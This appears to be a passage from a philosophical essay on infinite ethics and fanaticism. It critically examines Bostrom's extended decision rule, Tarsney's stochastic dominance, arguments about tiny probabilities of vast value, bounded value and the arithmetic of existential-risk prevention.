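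This arithmetic also undermines the utopian's argument. Infinity plus infinity is the same infinity, so in a world that already held infinite good, even a society that lasted forever would not change the total, and neither would the killing done to bring it about.

### The extended decision rule

Someone who thinks the universe is almost certainly infinite should still allow some chance that it is finite. If our acts make no difference in the infinite case, perhaps we should base our choice on the finite case. Feeding the starving is better than genocide if the universe is finite and no worse if it is infinite, which looks like a good reason to feed the starving.

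Some acts might also change the chance that the world's value is infinite. Bostrom's "extended decision rule" ranks acts by these chances first.

1. For each available act, take the chance that the world will contain infinite good and only finite bad. Subtract the chance that it will contain infinite bad and only finite good. Keep the acts for which the difference is largest.
2. If more than one act is left, suppose that the world's value is finite, and choose the act with the highest expected value on that supposition.

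The first step corrects Schlesinger's rule for Pascal's wager, which was based only on the chance of the reward. The subtraction excludes canonically infinite worlds, which contain infinite amounts of both good and bad.

Suppose a government has to choose between famine relief and a violent plan for a utopia, and makes these estimates:

| | Famine relief | Violent plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of infinite good, finite bad | 2.0% | 2.3% |
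| Chance of infinite bad, finite good | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Difference | 1.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Expected value if the world is finite | +1 million units | −5 million units |

The remaining probability, about 97% in each column, is for worlds that are finite or canonically infinite. The violent plan wins at the first step, so the government never reaches the last row. If the plan's chance of infinite bad were 1.3%, the two acts would tie at 1.0 points, and famine relief would win at the second step. At 1.4%, famine relief would win at the first step.

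The first step does not measure how good an infinite future would be, so an eternity with one mildly contented immortal counts as much as an eternity of flourishing galaxies. Bostrom suggests adding earlier steps for larger orders of infinity, but he is less sure how to rank infinite goods of the same order.

The requirement of "only finite bad" can also exclude a utopia for minor suffering. If one citizen of an endless utopia has a toothache each year, the utopia contains infinitely many bad experiences and does not count at the first step. A utopian can avoid this by adding up whole lives instead of experiences, since a good life with some toothache in it is still good. Counting lives would not help an endless version of Le Guin's Omelas, with a new child in the basement in every generation, because each of those children has a bad life. The extended decision rule therefore gives no credit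 for turning a finite world into an endless Omelas.

### A million species for almost nothing

Bostrom then imagines an act that is certain to wipe out a million human species in a galactic calamity. It also raises the chance of infinite good by 0.00000000000001% without changing the chance of infinite bad. The act increases the difference between these two chances, which comes first under the rule. The rule therefore makes the act right and refusing it wrong, even though the sacrifice would almost certainly achieve nothing.

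A person can easily avoid the conclusion of Pascal's wager by saying that they do not want heaven infinitely much. Bostrom points out that this answer is not available to someone who thinks a world's value is the sum of the value of its parts. On that view, if infinitely many people each have a life worth at least 1 unit, the total value is infinite, whatever anyone wants.

Such a person might accept the verdict, arguing that no one will ever face this choice. The strength of that defence depends on what we expect of a moral theory. By a strict standard, one monstrous verdict in any conceivable case is enough to refute a theory, while a more lenient standard requires only sensible advice in cases we might actually meet.

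But the rule applies to every choice we make. There may be a god who will create infinite good only if we act in some peculiar way, and since this is coherent, it presumably deserves some credence. If an act makes pleasing this god even slightly more likely, then under the rule it takes priority over preventing every famine and war. So even by the lenient standard, we need to know what the rule implies for ordinary life.

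### Whether the strange possibilities cancel out

One reply is that for every story in which genocide leads to infinite good, we can tell an equally likely story in which it leads to infinite bad. The stories cancel, so the acts tie on infinite value and we choose between them on finite considerations.

Bostrom answers that the cancellation would have to be exact, to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond. Our credences in such stories depend on loose analogies, the opinions of authorities and passing hunches, and it would be close to a miracle if those credences always balanced. If they do not, the reply makes matters worse, because a slight hunch in favour of genocide would be enough to require it.

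Another reply is that we do have some evidence that decent behaviour makes infinite good more likely. Bostrom calls this kind of premise an empirical stabilizing assumption. In his main example, our descendants discover new physics that lets them create infinitely many people in a universe that would otherwise be finite. Ending world hunger seems likely to raise the chance that humanity survives to do this and uses the power well, while gratuitous genocide seems likely to lower it.

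This is plausible about gratuitous genocide, but revolutionaries do not think their killing is gratuitous. Someone who believes that only a classless society would use such a power well could accept Bostrom's assumption and draw the opposite conclusion about the kulaks. The assumption also gives odd reasons for ordinary kindness. Caring for a dying patient has finite value, which matters only when the options are equally good in infinite terms, so a nurse would first have to ask whether the care made technology capable of infinite good more or less likely.

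The rule might also make studying infinite possibilities a top priority, since the slightest insight into them would be worth more than any finite good. Bostrom notes that this need not mean dropping everything else, because a fairer, richer and better educated society may be the most efficient way to gain such insight.

Bostrom thinks this rule stays closer than the other remedies to the idea of adding up value, and that its practical advice may not be very radical. But it can satisfy only a lax standard, since it depends on an assumption that is false in some possible worlds and may be false in ours. He also objects to the reasons it gives. If we found more and more evidence that the universe is canonically infinite and that our acts have hardly any influence on infinite outcomes, the rule would make the wrongness of mass murder depend on whatever small probability remained that this was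 false. He doubts that the wrongness of genocide could "really dangle on such a dainty thread."

This seems to me the deeper problem of the two, because it remains even when the rule gives the right answer.

 The thread would be just as thin if it happened to hold.

### Other ways out of paralysis

Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan propose comparing infinite worlds over larger and larger regions of space and time. They count one world as better if it always contains more value once the regions are large enough. Helping one person then improves an infinite world, because the world in which we help contains more value in every region large enough to include that person.

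Bostrom objects to the method using the example of a hotel with infinitely many rooms. In one arrangement, two out of every three rooms have a happy guest, and in another only one in three does. The method ranks the first arrangement higher, but the guests could change one into the other by swapping rooms, without anyone becoming happier or sadder. The method also leaves many pairs of worlds unranked. When it does rank a pair, it does not measure how much better one world is, so we cannot use it to weigh risks.

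An average value per region of space would supply that measure, but one person's acts cannot change the average of an infinite universe. With hyperreal numbers, a single life can change the total, but the adding has to start from some point in space, and Ord concedes that the universe does not seem to have such a point. Hyperreal numbers also give infinite goods the same absolute priority that the extended decision rule does.

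We could instead give less weight to people the farther away they are, but Bostrom finds this absurd. It also might not keep the total value finite, since value could increase with distance faster than the discount reduces it.

A more attractive idea is to count only what our acts cause. If nothing travels faster than light, we can probably affect only finitely many people, and saving one of them is a finite gain. Bostrom objects that we would then have to do good even when it does not make the world as a whole better. Most people could accept that, since they rescue a drowning child for the child's sake and not to improve the universe. His second, more serious objection is that current physics might be wrong, and any chance that our acts have infinitely many good and bad effects makes the expected value undefined again. Counting only effects also doesn't rule out the utopian's plan, because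 the endless society would be one of its effects.

Ignoring every possibility that involves infinite value would stop the utopian, but it distorts other decisions. Bostrom imagines a research council that can fund only one of two groups of physicists. The Oxford group's theory implies that the universe is canonically infinite, and the Cambridge group's theory implies that it is finite. A council that ignores infinite worlds must ignore the cases in which the Oxford theory is true, so it funds Cambridge even though the Oxford proposal is slightly stronger. Ignoring only very unlikely possibilities would not remove the problem, because an infinite universe is not very unlikely.

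The last proposal relies on the fact that an infinite universe would probably contain infinitely many exact copies of each of us. If you think of your choice as the choice of all your copies, saving one drowning child means saving infinitely many. The total value is still undefined, so Bostrom thinks the proposal could help only if combined with something like the average value per region. But if revolutionaries' copies all kill too, the number of deaths is infinite, and the revolutionaries can no longer say that the cost is finite.

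Bostrom concludes that every fix has serious side effects. He says that whether they are worth accepting to keep a theory that adds up value depends on how good the alternatives are.

### Endless misery on the other side

An attempt at utopia might instead produce an endless tyranny. The extended decision rule includes this possibility, but its result then depends on the difference between two guesses about things that have never happened.

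Suppose the planners think their revolution would raise the chance of an endless utopia by 3 in a billion and the chance of endless misery by 2 in a billion. The net change favours the revolution by 1 in a billion, so the rule requires it, no matter how many people it kills. If they think it would raise the chance of endless misery by 4 in a billion instead, the rule forbids it, however much finite good it would do.

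No evidence could settle which guess is right. A historian would have to watch a billion such revolutions to expect three extra utopias and two extra hells, and many billions to be confident that the revolutions add more utopias than hells. The planners usually want their revolution to go ahead, and they only have to lower their guess for the added chance of hell from 4 in a billion to 2.9 for the revolution to become a duty instead of an infinite wrong.

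The chances do not have to be small for this to happen. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, distinguishes small probabilities from small differences in probability. A candidate in an election may have a 50% chance of winning, which one more vote raises very slightly. Similarly, civilization might already have a 30% chance of an endless good future and a 10% chance of an endless bad one, and a revolution might change each figure in the ninth decimal place. A policy of ignoring tiny probabilities would not apply, since 30% and 10% are not tiny.

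Tarsney argues that we cannot consistently require people to refuse every sacrifice for a tiny shift of this kind. Such a requirement conflicts with three principles that are hard to give up: preferences should not be circular, we should prefer an option that is better in the relevant minimal sense, and any outcome could be better or worse than it is. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should settle for a middle position, that rationality permits either making the sacrifice or refusing it.

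### When finite differences can decide

Stochastic dominance, which Tarsney used to limit the risk of wronging someone, leads to a middle position of this kind. It compares options by their chances of reaching each level of value. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) applies it to infinite outcomes. In one example, two acts each have a 45% chance of infinite good and a 45% chance of infinite bad. In the remaining 10% of cases, the first act produces 10 units of value and the second produces 11.

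| Chance of a result at least this good | First act | Second act |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite good | 45% | 45% |
| 11 units | 45% | 55% |
| 10 units | 55% | 55% |
| Infinite bad | 100% | 100% |

Both expected values are undefined, but the second act dominates. In general, when two acts have the same chance of each infinite outcome, one dominates the other exactly when it does so in the finite cases. We can then ignore the infinite outcomes and choose as if the world were finite.

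The result holds even if the world is probably canonically infinite. Tarsney gives that case an 80% chance under both acts and treats its value as incomparable with any other. The act that does better in the finite cases still dominates. Saving lives is therefore better than taking them, as long as there is some chance that the world is finite and our acts don't change the probabilities of the infinite cases.

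A utopian plan fails this condition almost by definition, because its purpose is to raise the chance of an infinite good. The table compares the two rules for a plan that kills many people, makes the world worse if the world's value is finite, and does not affect the chance of a canonically infinite world. The alternative is to do nothing.

| Change in chance of endless utopia | Change in chance of endless misery | Extended decision rule | Stochastic dominance |
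|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| None | +1 in a billion | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| +3 in a billion | None | Required | Usually optional |
| +3 in a billion | +2 in a billion | Required | Optional |
| +3 in a billion | +4 in a billion | Forbidden | Optional |

In the last three rows, the plan is more likely to reach the highest level and less likely to reach the level of ordinary peace, so neither option dominates. Anyone who wants to rule out the plan by dominance has to show that it does not improve the chance of utopia at all.

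The condition is hard for ordinary acts to meet too, since famine relief may also slightly change the chances of infinite outcomes. If famine relief makes endless good more likely and endless misery less likely, as Bostrom's assumption about future technology suggests, it still dominates a massacre. If it raises both chances or lowers both, dominance doesn't settle which act is better.

The third row includes the word "usually" because none of us knows how much value the rest of the universe contains. Tarsney shows that this uncertainty can make dominance stricter. In one of his examples, a sure gain of 1 unit reduces the chance of ending up below any given level of value by at most about 0.1% in relative terms, while a 1% chance of infinite good reduces it by 1% at every level. The chance of infinite good therefore dominates any sure gain of up to about 10 units. For larger gains, either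 choice is rational. We are then required to give up only a limited amount of finite good for a chance of infinite good, whereas the argument about utopia requires us to give up any amount.

The finite loss worth accepting for a chance of infinite good rises in proportion to our uncertainty about the universe's value. If we are unsure of that value by about a billion lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of infinite good is worth about one life. If we are unsure by 10³⁰ lives, the same chance is worth about 10²¹ lives. A million species of ten billion people each total 10¹⁶ lives, so dominance would then require accepting a calamity like Bostrom's for that chance. Tarsney would see such a result as an important discovery about what rationality requires, not as a refutation of dominance, because he thinks the case for dominance is much stronger than our intuitions about extreme gambles.

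Even when the uncertainty is small enough to make the calamity optional, dominance does not forbid it. Forbidding it requires a constraint against killing. Bostrom thinks the outlook is slightly more hopeful for theories that first rule out acts such as unjustified killing and then choose the best of what is left. Such a constraint would protect the million species from deliberate destruction, but it would not protect people who need help, because a government forbidden to kill could still have to close its hospitals and spend the money on a tiny increase in the chance of infinite good.

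## A small donation and a tiny chance of endless happy lives

Bostrom's galactic calamity involves killing on an enormous scale, so anyone who believes in constraints can refuse it without appealing to probability. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, describes a choice that involves no killing. A donor can give $2,000 to a charity that distributes bednets, certain that it will prevent one death from malaria, or give it to speculative research on positronium. Positronium is matter made of electrons paired with their antiparticles, and it will be common in the very distant future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, computers made of positronium could run the minds of happy people forever. There is a tiny chance that the research will succeed only with this donation, and that infinitely many blissful lives will follow.

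The research has the higher expected value. This would be true even if its chance of success were one in 10¹⁰⁰ (10¹⁰⁰ is greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe) and the bednets would save a billion lives instead of one. But a donor who chose the research would then almost certainly be letting a billion people die for nothing.

Most people would buy the bednets. To justify that choice, they have to either reject expected value as a guide when the chance is tiny or deny that the happy lives would be infinitely good. They can't appeal to a moral constraint, because the donor wrongs no one by giving to either charity.

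### The same problem without infinity

Denying that anything is infinitely good does little to help the donor, because Wilkinson defines fanaticism using only finite goods. A fanatic believes that for any good you could have for certain, and any probability above zero, however small, some finite good is so great that this chance of it would be better than the certain good.

Suppose the bednets would save one life and the research has a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. By the rule of expected value, the research is better if success would create more than a trillion equally good lives.

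Anyone who accepts this finite view must also choose the research when it could produce infinitely many blissful lives. They think some finite number of such lives would be worth the gamble at the donor's odds, and infinitely many at the same odds would be better. So a donor who wants to refuse the infinite gamble must also reject fanaticism about finite goods.

When the prize is finite, evidence about the odds can change the decision, as it can with a finite heaven. But someone asking for money can always promise a bigger prize. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, retells Bostrom's story of a stranger who asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. If you think there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the stranger is telling the truth, the offer has an expected value of 1,000 happy days.

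The natural defence is to trust the stranger less as the promises grow. This works only if an offer ten times as large is at most a tenth as credible. That may be reasonable for strangers who claim magic powers, but it is less clearly so for theories in physics, since one that allows 10⁵⁰ future lives need not be a thousand times less likely than one that allows 10⁴⁷.

### A chain of small improvements

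Beckstead and Thomas show how a series of sensible choices leads to fanaticism, absurd as it sounds. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ten-year ticket with a 0.1% chance of failing, then to swap that for a hundred-year ticket that is slightly less reliable again. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

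The chain of trades is shorter if each trade cuts the chance of success by more. Suppose a charity can save one life for certain, and each trade multiplies the number of lives by ten but lowers the chance of success by 1% of its current level.

| Trades made | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 2 | 98.01% | 100 |
| 69 | just under 50% | 10⁶⁹ |
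| 459 | just under 1% | 10⁴⁵⁹ |
| 1,375 | just under one in a million | 10¹³⁷⁵ |

Each trade looks like an improvement. It would be strange to insist on saving one person when you could have a 99% chance of saving ten, or to refuse a slightly lower chance of saving a hundred. But if each plan is better than the one before it, the last plan should be better than the first, and the charity should give up a certain rescue for a less than one in a million chance of saving far more people.

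No universe we know of could contain 10¹³⁷⁵ people, but the chain doesn't depend on such large numbers. If each trade raised the prize by only 2%, the last prize would be about 670 billion times the first, and the expected number of lives would still rise at every step. Each trade would be less tempting, though, and the argument is persuasive largely because the trades are tempting. Someone who thinks ten times as many lives is not enough at some step can ask for a thousand or a trillion times as many, and the chain continues as long as some finite number would be enough.

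There are three ways to respond:

- Accept the last plan, and with it fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas call this being reckless.
- Refuse one of the trades, however large the prize becomes. They call this being timid. At some point, a timid person will not accept a slightly lower chance of success even to save unimaginably many more people.
- Deny that betterness is transitive. Transitivity is the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Without it, every trade can be an improvement even though the last plan is worse than the first.

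Giving up transitivity explains why we might like every trade and still hate the result, but it doesn't settle when the charity should stop. If the charity always chooses the better of the two plans in front of it, it will still end up with the last one. If it then prefers the original plan, it will pay a little to go back, and someone can take it through the same trades again until its money runs out. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they think it is fair to take the idea more seriously because the other two responses are so unattractive.

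### Further arguments for fanaticism

A timid person might say that having to refuse one trade is a minor drawback of avoiding fanaticism. Wilkinson allows that the chain argument may not persuade everyone, and offers other arguments to show what we would have to accept if we refused the trade.

One of them concerns scale. Suppose a donor thinks that a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people, however large, is no better than saving 1,000 for certain, but that a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 billion is better than saving one for certain. If we multiply both numbers of lives in the second comparison by 1,000, the donor has to change the ranking, because on the donor's first view a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 trillion is not better than saving 1,000 for certain. To avoid this reversal, the donor would have to say that no prize at those odds is better than saving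 one person for certain, or even than giving one person a pleasant minute. Then there must be two probabilities between one in a million and certainty, as close together as we like, where the greatest prize at the lower probability is no better than the most trivial prize at the higher one.

The argument is strong against people who think every life adds the same amount of value but want to be cautious about risk. It is weaker against people who think value is bounded, because for them saving 1,000 times as many people does not produce 1,000 times as much value. They therefore have no reason to expect the ranking to stay the same.

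Beckstead and Thomas give an argument that applies to every timid view. Suppose a timid person thinks that a 9.9% chance of any number of happy lives is no better than a 10% chance of 1,000. Now suppose a distant galaxy that we cannot affect has a 9.9% chance of containing 1,000 happy people. We can choose between two projects in our own galaxy, and one random event determines what happens in both galaxies.

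| | 9.9% chance | 0.1% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy contains | 1,000 lives | 0 | 0 |
| Modest project creates | 0 | 1,000 lives | 0 |
| Grand project creates | 1 trillion lives | 0 | 0 |

Considered alone, the grand project is plainly better, because it is 99 times as likely to succeed and would create a billion times as many people. But if we include the distant galaxy, the modest project gives a 10% chance of 1,000 lives, while the grand project gives a 9.9% chance of a trillion and 1,000 lives. The timid person must say that the grand project is no better, because of people in another galaxy whom neither project affects. Barrington found that views putting one good above any amount of another depend on unaffected people in the same kind of way.

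Wilkinson adds an argument about people who lived long ago. Tarsney showed that stochastic dominance can require us to take a long shot when we are uncertain enough about the value of the rest of the universe. Suppose all this uncertainty concerns life in the Indus Valley, home to a Bronze Age civilization about which archaeologists still have much to learn. A donor who rejects fanaticism but accepts dominance should then choose the long shot. Yet the donor knows that years of research would settle how good those lives were and that, whatever the answer, the long shot would then be no better than the certain gain. Wilkinson concludes that "the cure is worse than the disease," because he finds choosing the long shot under these conditions more absurd than fanaticism.

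### Russell's lotteries and Tarsney's circle

The arguments about galaxies and the Indus Valley both rest on principles that sound undeniable but cannot be true in general, as Russell (2021) shows in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*.

The argument about galaxies assumes that events we cannot affect never change which of our options is better. Russell tests this with a version of the St. Petersburg game in which the prizes are happy lives. A plain lottery has the game's usual odds and prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Two altered lotteries also depend on the flip of one extra coin. If it lands heads, the "heads" lottery creates twice as many lives as the plain lottery, minus one, and the "tails" lottery creates a single life. If it lands tails, the two lotteries swap prizes.

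Each altered lottery has a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on. The plain lottery has the same chances of 2, 4 and 8, so it is better than either. If distant events don't matter, it should be better to run the plain lottery both here and in a distant galaxy than to run the heads lottery here and the tails lottery there. But if the plain lottery creates 8 lives, running it in both places creates 16, while the altered lotteries create 15 and 1, which is also 16. The totals match however the coins land, so the two arrangements must be equally good.

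If only the number of happy lives matters, we have to give up either stochastic dominance or the principle that distant events never matter. A version of the principle limited to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes is consistent with dominance and still supports fanaticism. Russell doubts that we can justify this version, because the reason for ignoring a distant galaxy has nothing to do with how many outcomes a gamble has.

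The argument about the Indus Valley has a worse problem, which is that fanaticism violates the principle it relies on. According to that principle, if one option would be no better than another whatever we learned, it is no better now. But a fanatic can construct a lottery that is better than every one of its own prizes, as the St. Petersburg game is for someone who goes by expected value. Suppose there are two such lotteries, run independently, with slightly larger prizes in the second. The second is better by stochastic dominance. Yet whichever prize we learn it has given, that prize is finite and so no better than the first lottery, which we have not yet played. Wilkinson's principle and stochastic dominance therefore together imply that fanaticism is false.

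I think the argument about galaxies holds up better against this objection than the argument about the Indus Valley. Many principles fail in infinite cases, but we go on using them in finite ones, and the example with the two projects has only three possible outcomes. Wilkinson's argument needs a background with infinitely many possible values, so it can't be restricted to finite cases as easily. Russell finds neither argument persuasive and does not know whether fanaticism is true.

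Tarsney considers people who want a firm rule against fanaticism, such as the rule that saving one more life for certain is always better than shifting a one-in-a-million probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better it is. Imagine a raffle with a million tickets, in which the winning ticket determines how many people survive. At the start, 1,000,001 people survive whichever ticket wins.

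The organizers then offer a series of changes. The first saves one more person on every ticket except ticket 1, where the number of survivors falls to 1. The second saves one more person on every ticket except ticket 2, where the number falls to 2, and so on through all the tickets. Each change almost certainly saves one more life, with a one-in-a-million chance of a much worse outcome, so the person accepts them all. At the end, 1,000,000 people survive whichever ticket wins, which is one fewer than at the start, even though the person considered every change an improvement.

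Tarsney therefore recommends the middle position, that either choice is rationally permissible. Wilkinson's donor may then fund the research or buy the bednets. On this view, the donor has no duty to let someone die for a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance, though it remains open which choice is better.

### What a fanatic has to accept

Some fanatics face a finite version of the argument about utopia. In a dialogue by Kosonen, Satan asks Pascal to accept a coin flip on humanity's behalf. If the coin lands heads, humanity will settle distant galaxies and live in bliss until the universe runs down. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, after which Satan will return with the same offer. There is time for about 20 million offers before life on Earth becomes impossible. The coin is so biased that the chance of getting at least one head in all those flips is one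 in a googolplex, a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. But a head would create a thousand googolplex happy planets.

The expected number of happy planets is therefore 1,000, in exchange for a billion years of torment on one planet, and Pascal accepts. When the odds turn out even worse, Satan raises the prize, and Pascal accepts again. This utopia is finite and will almost certainly never exist, but its expected value justifies torturing everyone alive.

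Fanaticism can also stop people from building a utopia. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology. They are very confident, but not certain, that no one can ever produce infinite value, and they are correct. They can use their vast resources either to create an extremely good finite utopia or to keep looking for a way to produce infinite value. If they prefer any chance of an infinite good to every finite good, they will spend nearly everything on the search and never have a reason to stop, like the movement whose plan for an infinitely good utopia keeps failing.

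Wilkinson replies that our reactions to such cases are unreliable because people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If we treat 1% as zero, we can hardly trust our reactions to a chance of one in a trillion. These mistakes weaken the case against fanaticism, but they involve probabilities that people failed to grasp, and many philosophers still find fanaticism repugnant after working through the arithmetic.

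In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk explains our unease more charitably. Suppose a reliable expert says that a small donation has a 1-in-80-quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. The expected number of lives saved is 1.25, slightly more than the one life you could save for certain. But even a superb expert has some margin of error, and if the estimated probability is off by up to 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. You should therefore be quite unsure which choice is better, even if fanaticism is true.

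This explains why we might hesitate over a close case, but it doesn't give us a reason to choose the certain rescue when the donation could save far more people. If it could save 100 times as many at the same odds, the expected number saved would be between 25 and 225, and even the bottom of that range is more than the certain rescue would save.

### Bounded value

A ceiling on value is the most natural reason to refuse one of the trades in the chain. Once the prize is close to the ceiling, making it a trillion times larger adds almost no value, so even a tiny loss of probability outweighs the gain. In the case of Ivan's child, the ceiling had to be very low to rule out the torture. A ceiling raises further difficulties when it is applied to risky choices.

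Some of them arise at ordinary odds. Beckstead and Thomas consider a fair coin that gives you 10 billion years of happy life if it lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Someone offers to extend the happy life to 10⁸⁰ years if you accept one more second of misery on tails. If 10 billion years already takes you close enough to the ceiling, you should refuse, even though you would have an even chance of getting the far longer life.

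A ceiling can also lead a theory to recommend an option that is better for no one and worse for some. Kosonen proves that this sometimes happens when bounded theories are combined with the view that the good of different people adds up. The formula used for Ivan's child shows how. It values N happy lives together at B × N/(N + B), where B is the ceiling.

Suppose the ceiling is 1 million units, a million people are safe, and another 2 million are in danger. A cautious rescue would certainly save 800,000 of those in danger, chosen at random. A bold rescue would have a 50% chance of saving all 2 million and would otherwise save none.

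| | Cautious rescue | Bold rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Each endangered person's chance of survival | 40% | 50% |
| Expected number saved | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected value with the ceiling | about 643,000 units | 625,000 units |

The ceiling favours the cautious rescue, although that rescue gives everyone in danger a worse chance of survival and makes no difference to anyone else. Many people would still choose it to avoid the risk of losing all 2 million. But they would find it hard to say for whose sake, since everyone in danger has reason to want the bold rescue.

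A ceiling on value doesn't get rid of long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians have good evidence that past generations also lived very well. Its citizens cannot quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was horrible and someone falsified the records to spare later generations from knowing. They must choose between a project that will benefit everyone alive if the records are true and one that will benefit a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true.

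Suppose the ceiling is again 1 million units, and the good lives recorded so far would add up to about 10 billion units without it. An extra unit of happiness then raises the value of the world by only about a hundred-millionth of a unit, so a project that gives everyone alive 1,000 units of happiness between them is worth about 0.00001 units. But if the conspiracy theory is true, past horrors cancel most of the past good, the world is far below its ceiling, and an extra unit of happiness adds almost a full unit of value. If the theory has a one-in-10,000 chance of being true, a project that gives a few people a single unit only if it is true is worth about 0.0001 units, ten times as much as the project that benefits everyone. The citizens should therefore pass up the project that helps everyone alive because of past horrors that almost certainly never happened.

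### Ignoring small probabilities

The alternative is to leave value unlimited but ignore sufficiently unlikely outcomes. The donor could then dismiss the positronium research because its chance of success is below some threshold, such as one in 100,000. Monton, who defended Pascal against the gambler's dice, also supports such a rule. He argues that maximizing expected value is a good policy for someone who gambles many times, but that each of us lives only once and cannot repeat an unlikely gamble often enough to expect a win.

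Wilkinson answers that morality concerns many people's choices, not one person's luck, and if they all take good long shots, some will succeed. This is reasonable when the odds are one in a million and millions of people face similar choices. But at odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰, even 8 billion donors taking separate gambles would almost certainly all fail. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many people making such choices, but then the success of a policy of taking long shots depends on people the donor will never meet.

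The rule is also hard to state. Suppose a treatment has a 50% chance of giving someone ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely unlikely. If every way counts as a separate outcome, the rule excludes them all and the treatment seems worthless. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version, which ignores only the extremes of what an option might bring, such as the best 0.001% and the worst 0.001% of results, except to break ties.

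This version still draws a sharp line. A chance slightly below 0.001% of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance slightly above 0.001% of creating just one. The rule also permits long shots nearly as extreme as those it excludes, because a 0.0011% chance of a large enough prize is better than any certain good. Moving the line does not help, since there will be long shots just above it wherever we put it.

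Kowalczyk raises a more basic objection with an imagined case. A volcano threatens a small island with one person on it and a large island with four. The captain of the only rescue boat can certainly reach the small island, but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one because the sea around it is usually too rough.

First suppose no one knows who is on which island, and each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. If the captain goes there, each person has a 1/5 chance of survival, or 3/15. If the captain goes to the large island, each person has a 4/5 chance of being there and a 1/3 chance of rescue if they are, which gives a 4/15 chance of survival. Going to the large island gives everyone a better chance, so it seems to be the better choice. Learning who lives on which island wouldn't change how many people each choice would save, in either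 calm or rough weather. Since it doesn't matter which particular people survive, going to the large island should still be better.

The same reasoning applies at much longer odds. Suppose one person is on the small island, 2 million are on the large one, and the boat has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the large island. No one knows who is where, so each person has about a one-in-2-million chance of being saved if the boat heads for the small island, and about one in a million if it heads for the large one. A captain who ignores one-in-a-million chances will head for the small island and halve everyone's chance of being saved.

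Someone who ignores small probabilities in their own life could still object to this, because they have nothing to gain from the lower chance of survival. Kowalczyk's argument is therefore only against discounting small chances when judging what is best overall. It does not rule out people discounting them for themselves.

The most doubtful step is the move from not knowing who is on which island to knowing. Once we know that a particular woman is alone on the small island, sending the boat elsewhere takes a guaranteed rescue from her and gives each of the others a one-in-a-million chance of rescue. Someone who takes the separateness of persons seriously may think this changes what the captain should do. Kowalczyk claims only that heading for the large island is better, not that the captain must do it.

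The argument also supports the positronium research less than it seems to. Everyone on the islands already exists and will die without help, so we can ask which choice gives each of them a better chance. The people the research would create, like the new citizens of Ivan's happy world, lose nothing if they never exist. A person could therefore accept very long odds to rescue people but not to create happy lives.

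### Bostrom's sum

Unlike the positronium research, efforts to prevent human extinction already receive funding. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calculates the value of slightly reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out early or permanently loses the chance of a good future. Calculations like this are the basis for Torres's charge that longtermists would sacrifice people alive today.

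Bostrom makes two calculations. The more cautious one counts only human beings on Earth. If a billion people can live here at a time for another billion years, and a normal life lasts about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then saves an expected

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

which is 100 million. Bostrom gives the result as at least a hundred times the value of a million lives, and this is correct.

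The other calculation allows for minds that run on computers throughout the reachable universe. Bostrom estimates that these could live at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, and gives the estimate only a 1% chance of being right. The reduction in risk is one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰. The expected number of lives saved is

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰.

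The paper instead puts the value at "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰. Given the paper's inputs, this figure is too small by a factor of ten billion. It would be right for a risk reduction of 10⁻³⁰. Tarsney quotes the sum as Bostrom printed it. The error does not affect Bostrom's conclusion, because the correct figure makes reducing the risk seem even more important.

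The result hardly depends on the 1% either. The reduction would be worth less than one life only if we lowered our credence in the estimate of 10⁵² lives from 1% to below 10⁻³². No one has evidence about the far future that could justify a credence that low.

The sum limits the reduction's worth to 10³⁰ lives, but only about 8 billion people are alive. In practice, a finite good of this size justifies any sacrifice humanity could make, so it protects living people no more than an infinite one would.

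A ceiling on value lowers the figure but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the ceiling is 1 trillion units and about 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of early extinction, and that survival would bring Bostrom's cautious 10¹⁶ further lives. Adding one happy life is then worth only about 0.08 units on average, because a world that survives will be so close to the ceiling that one more life adds almost nothing. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a trillion is worth about 0.9 units, as much as adding 11 lives. Without the ceiling, it would be worth 10,000 lives. As Tarsney points out, someone who believes in a ceiling and expects a very good future may still prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to a guaranteed benefit.

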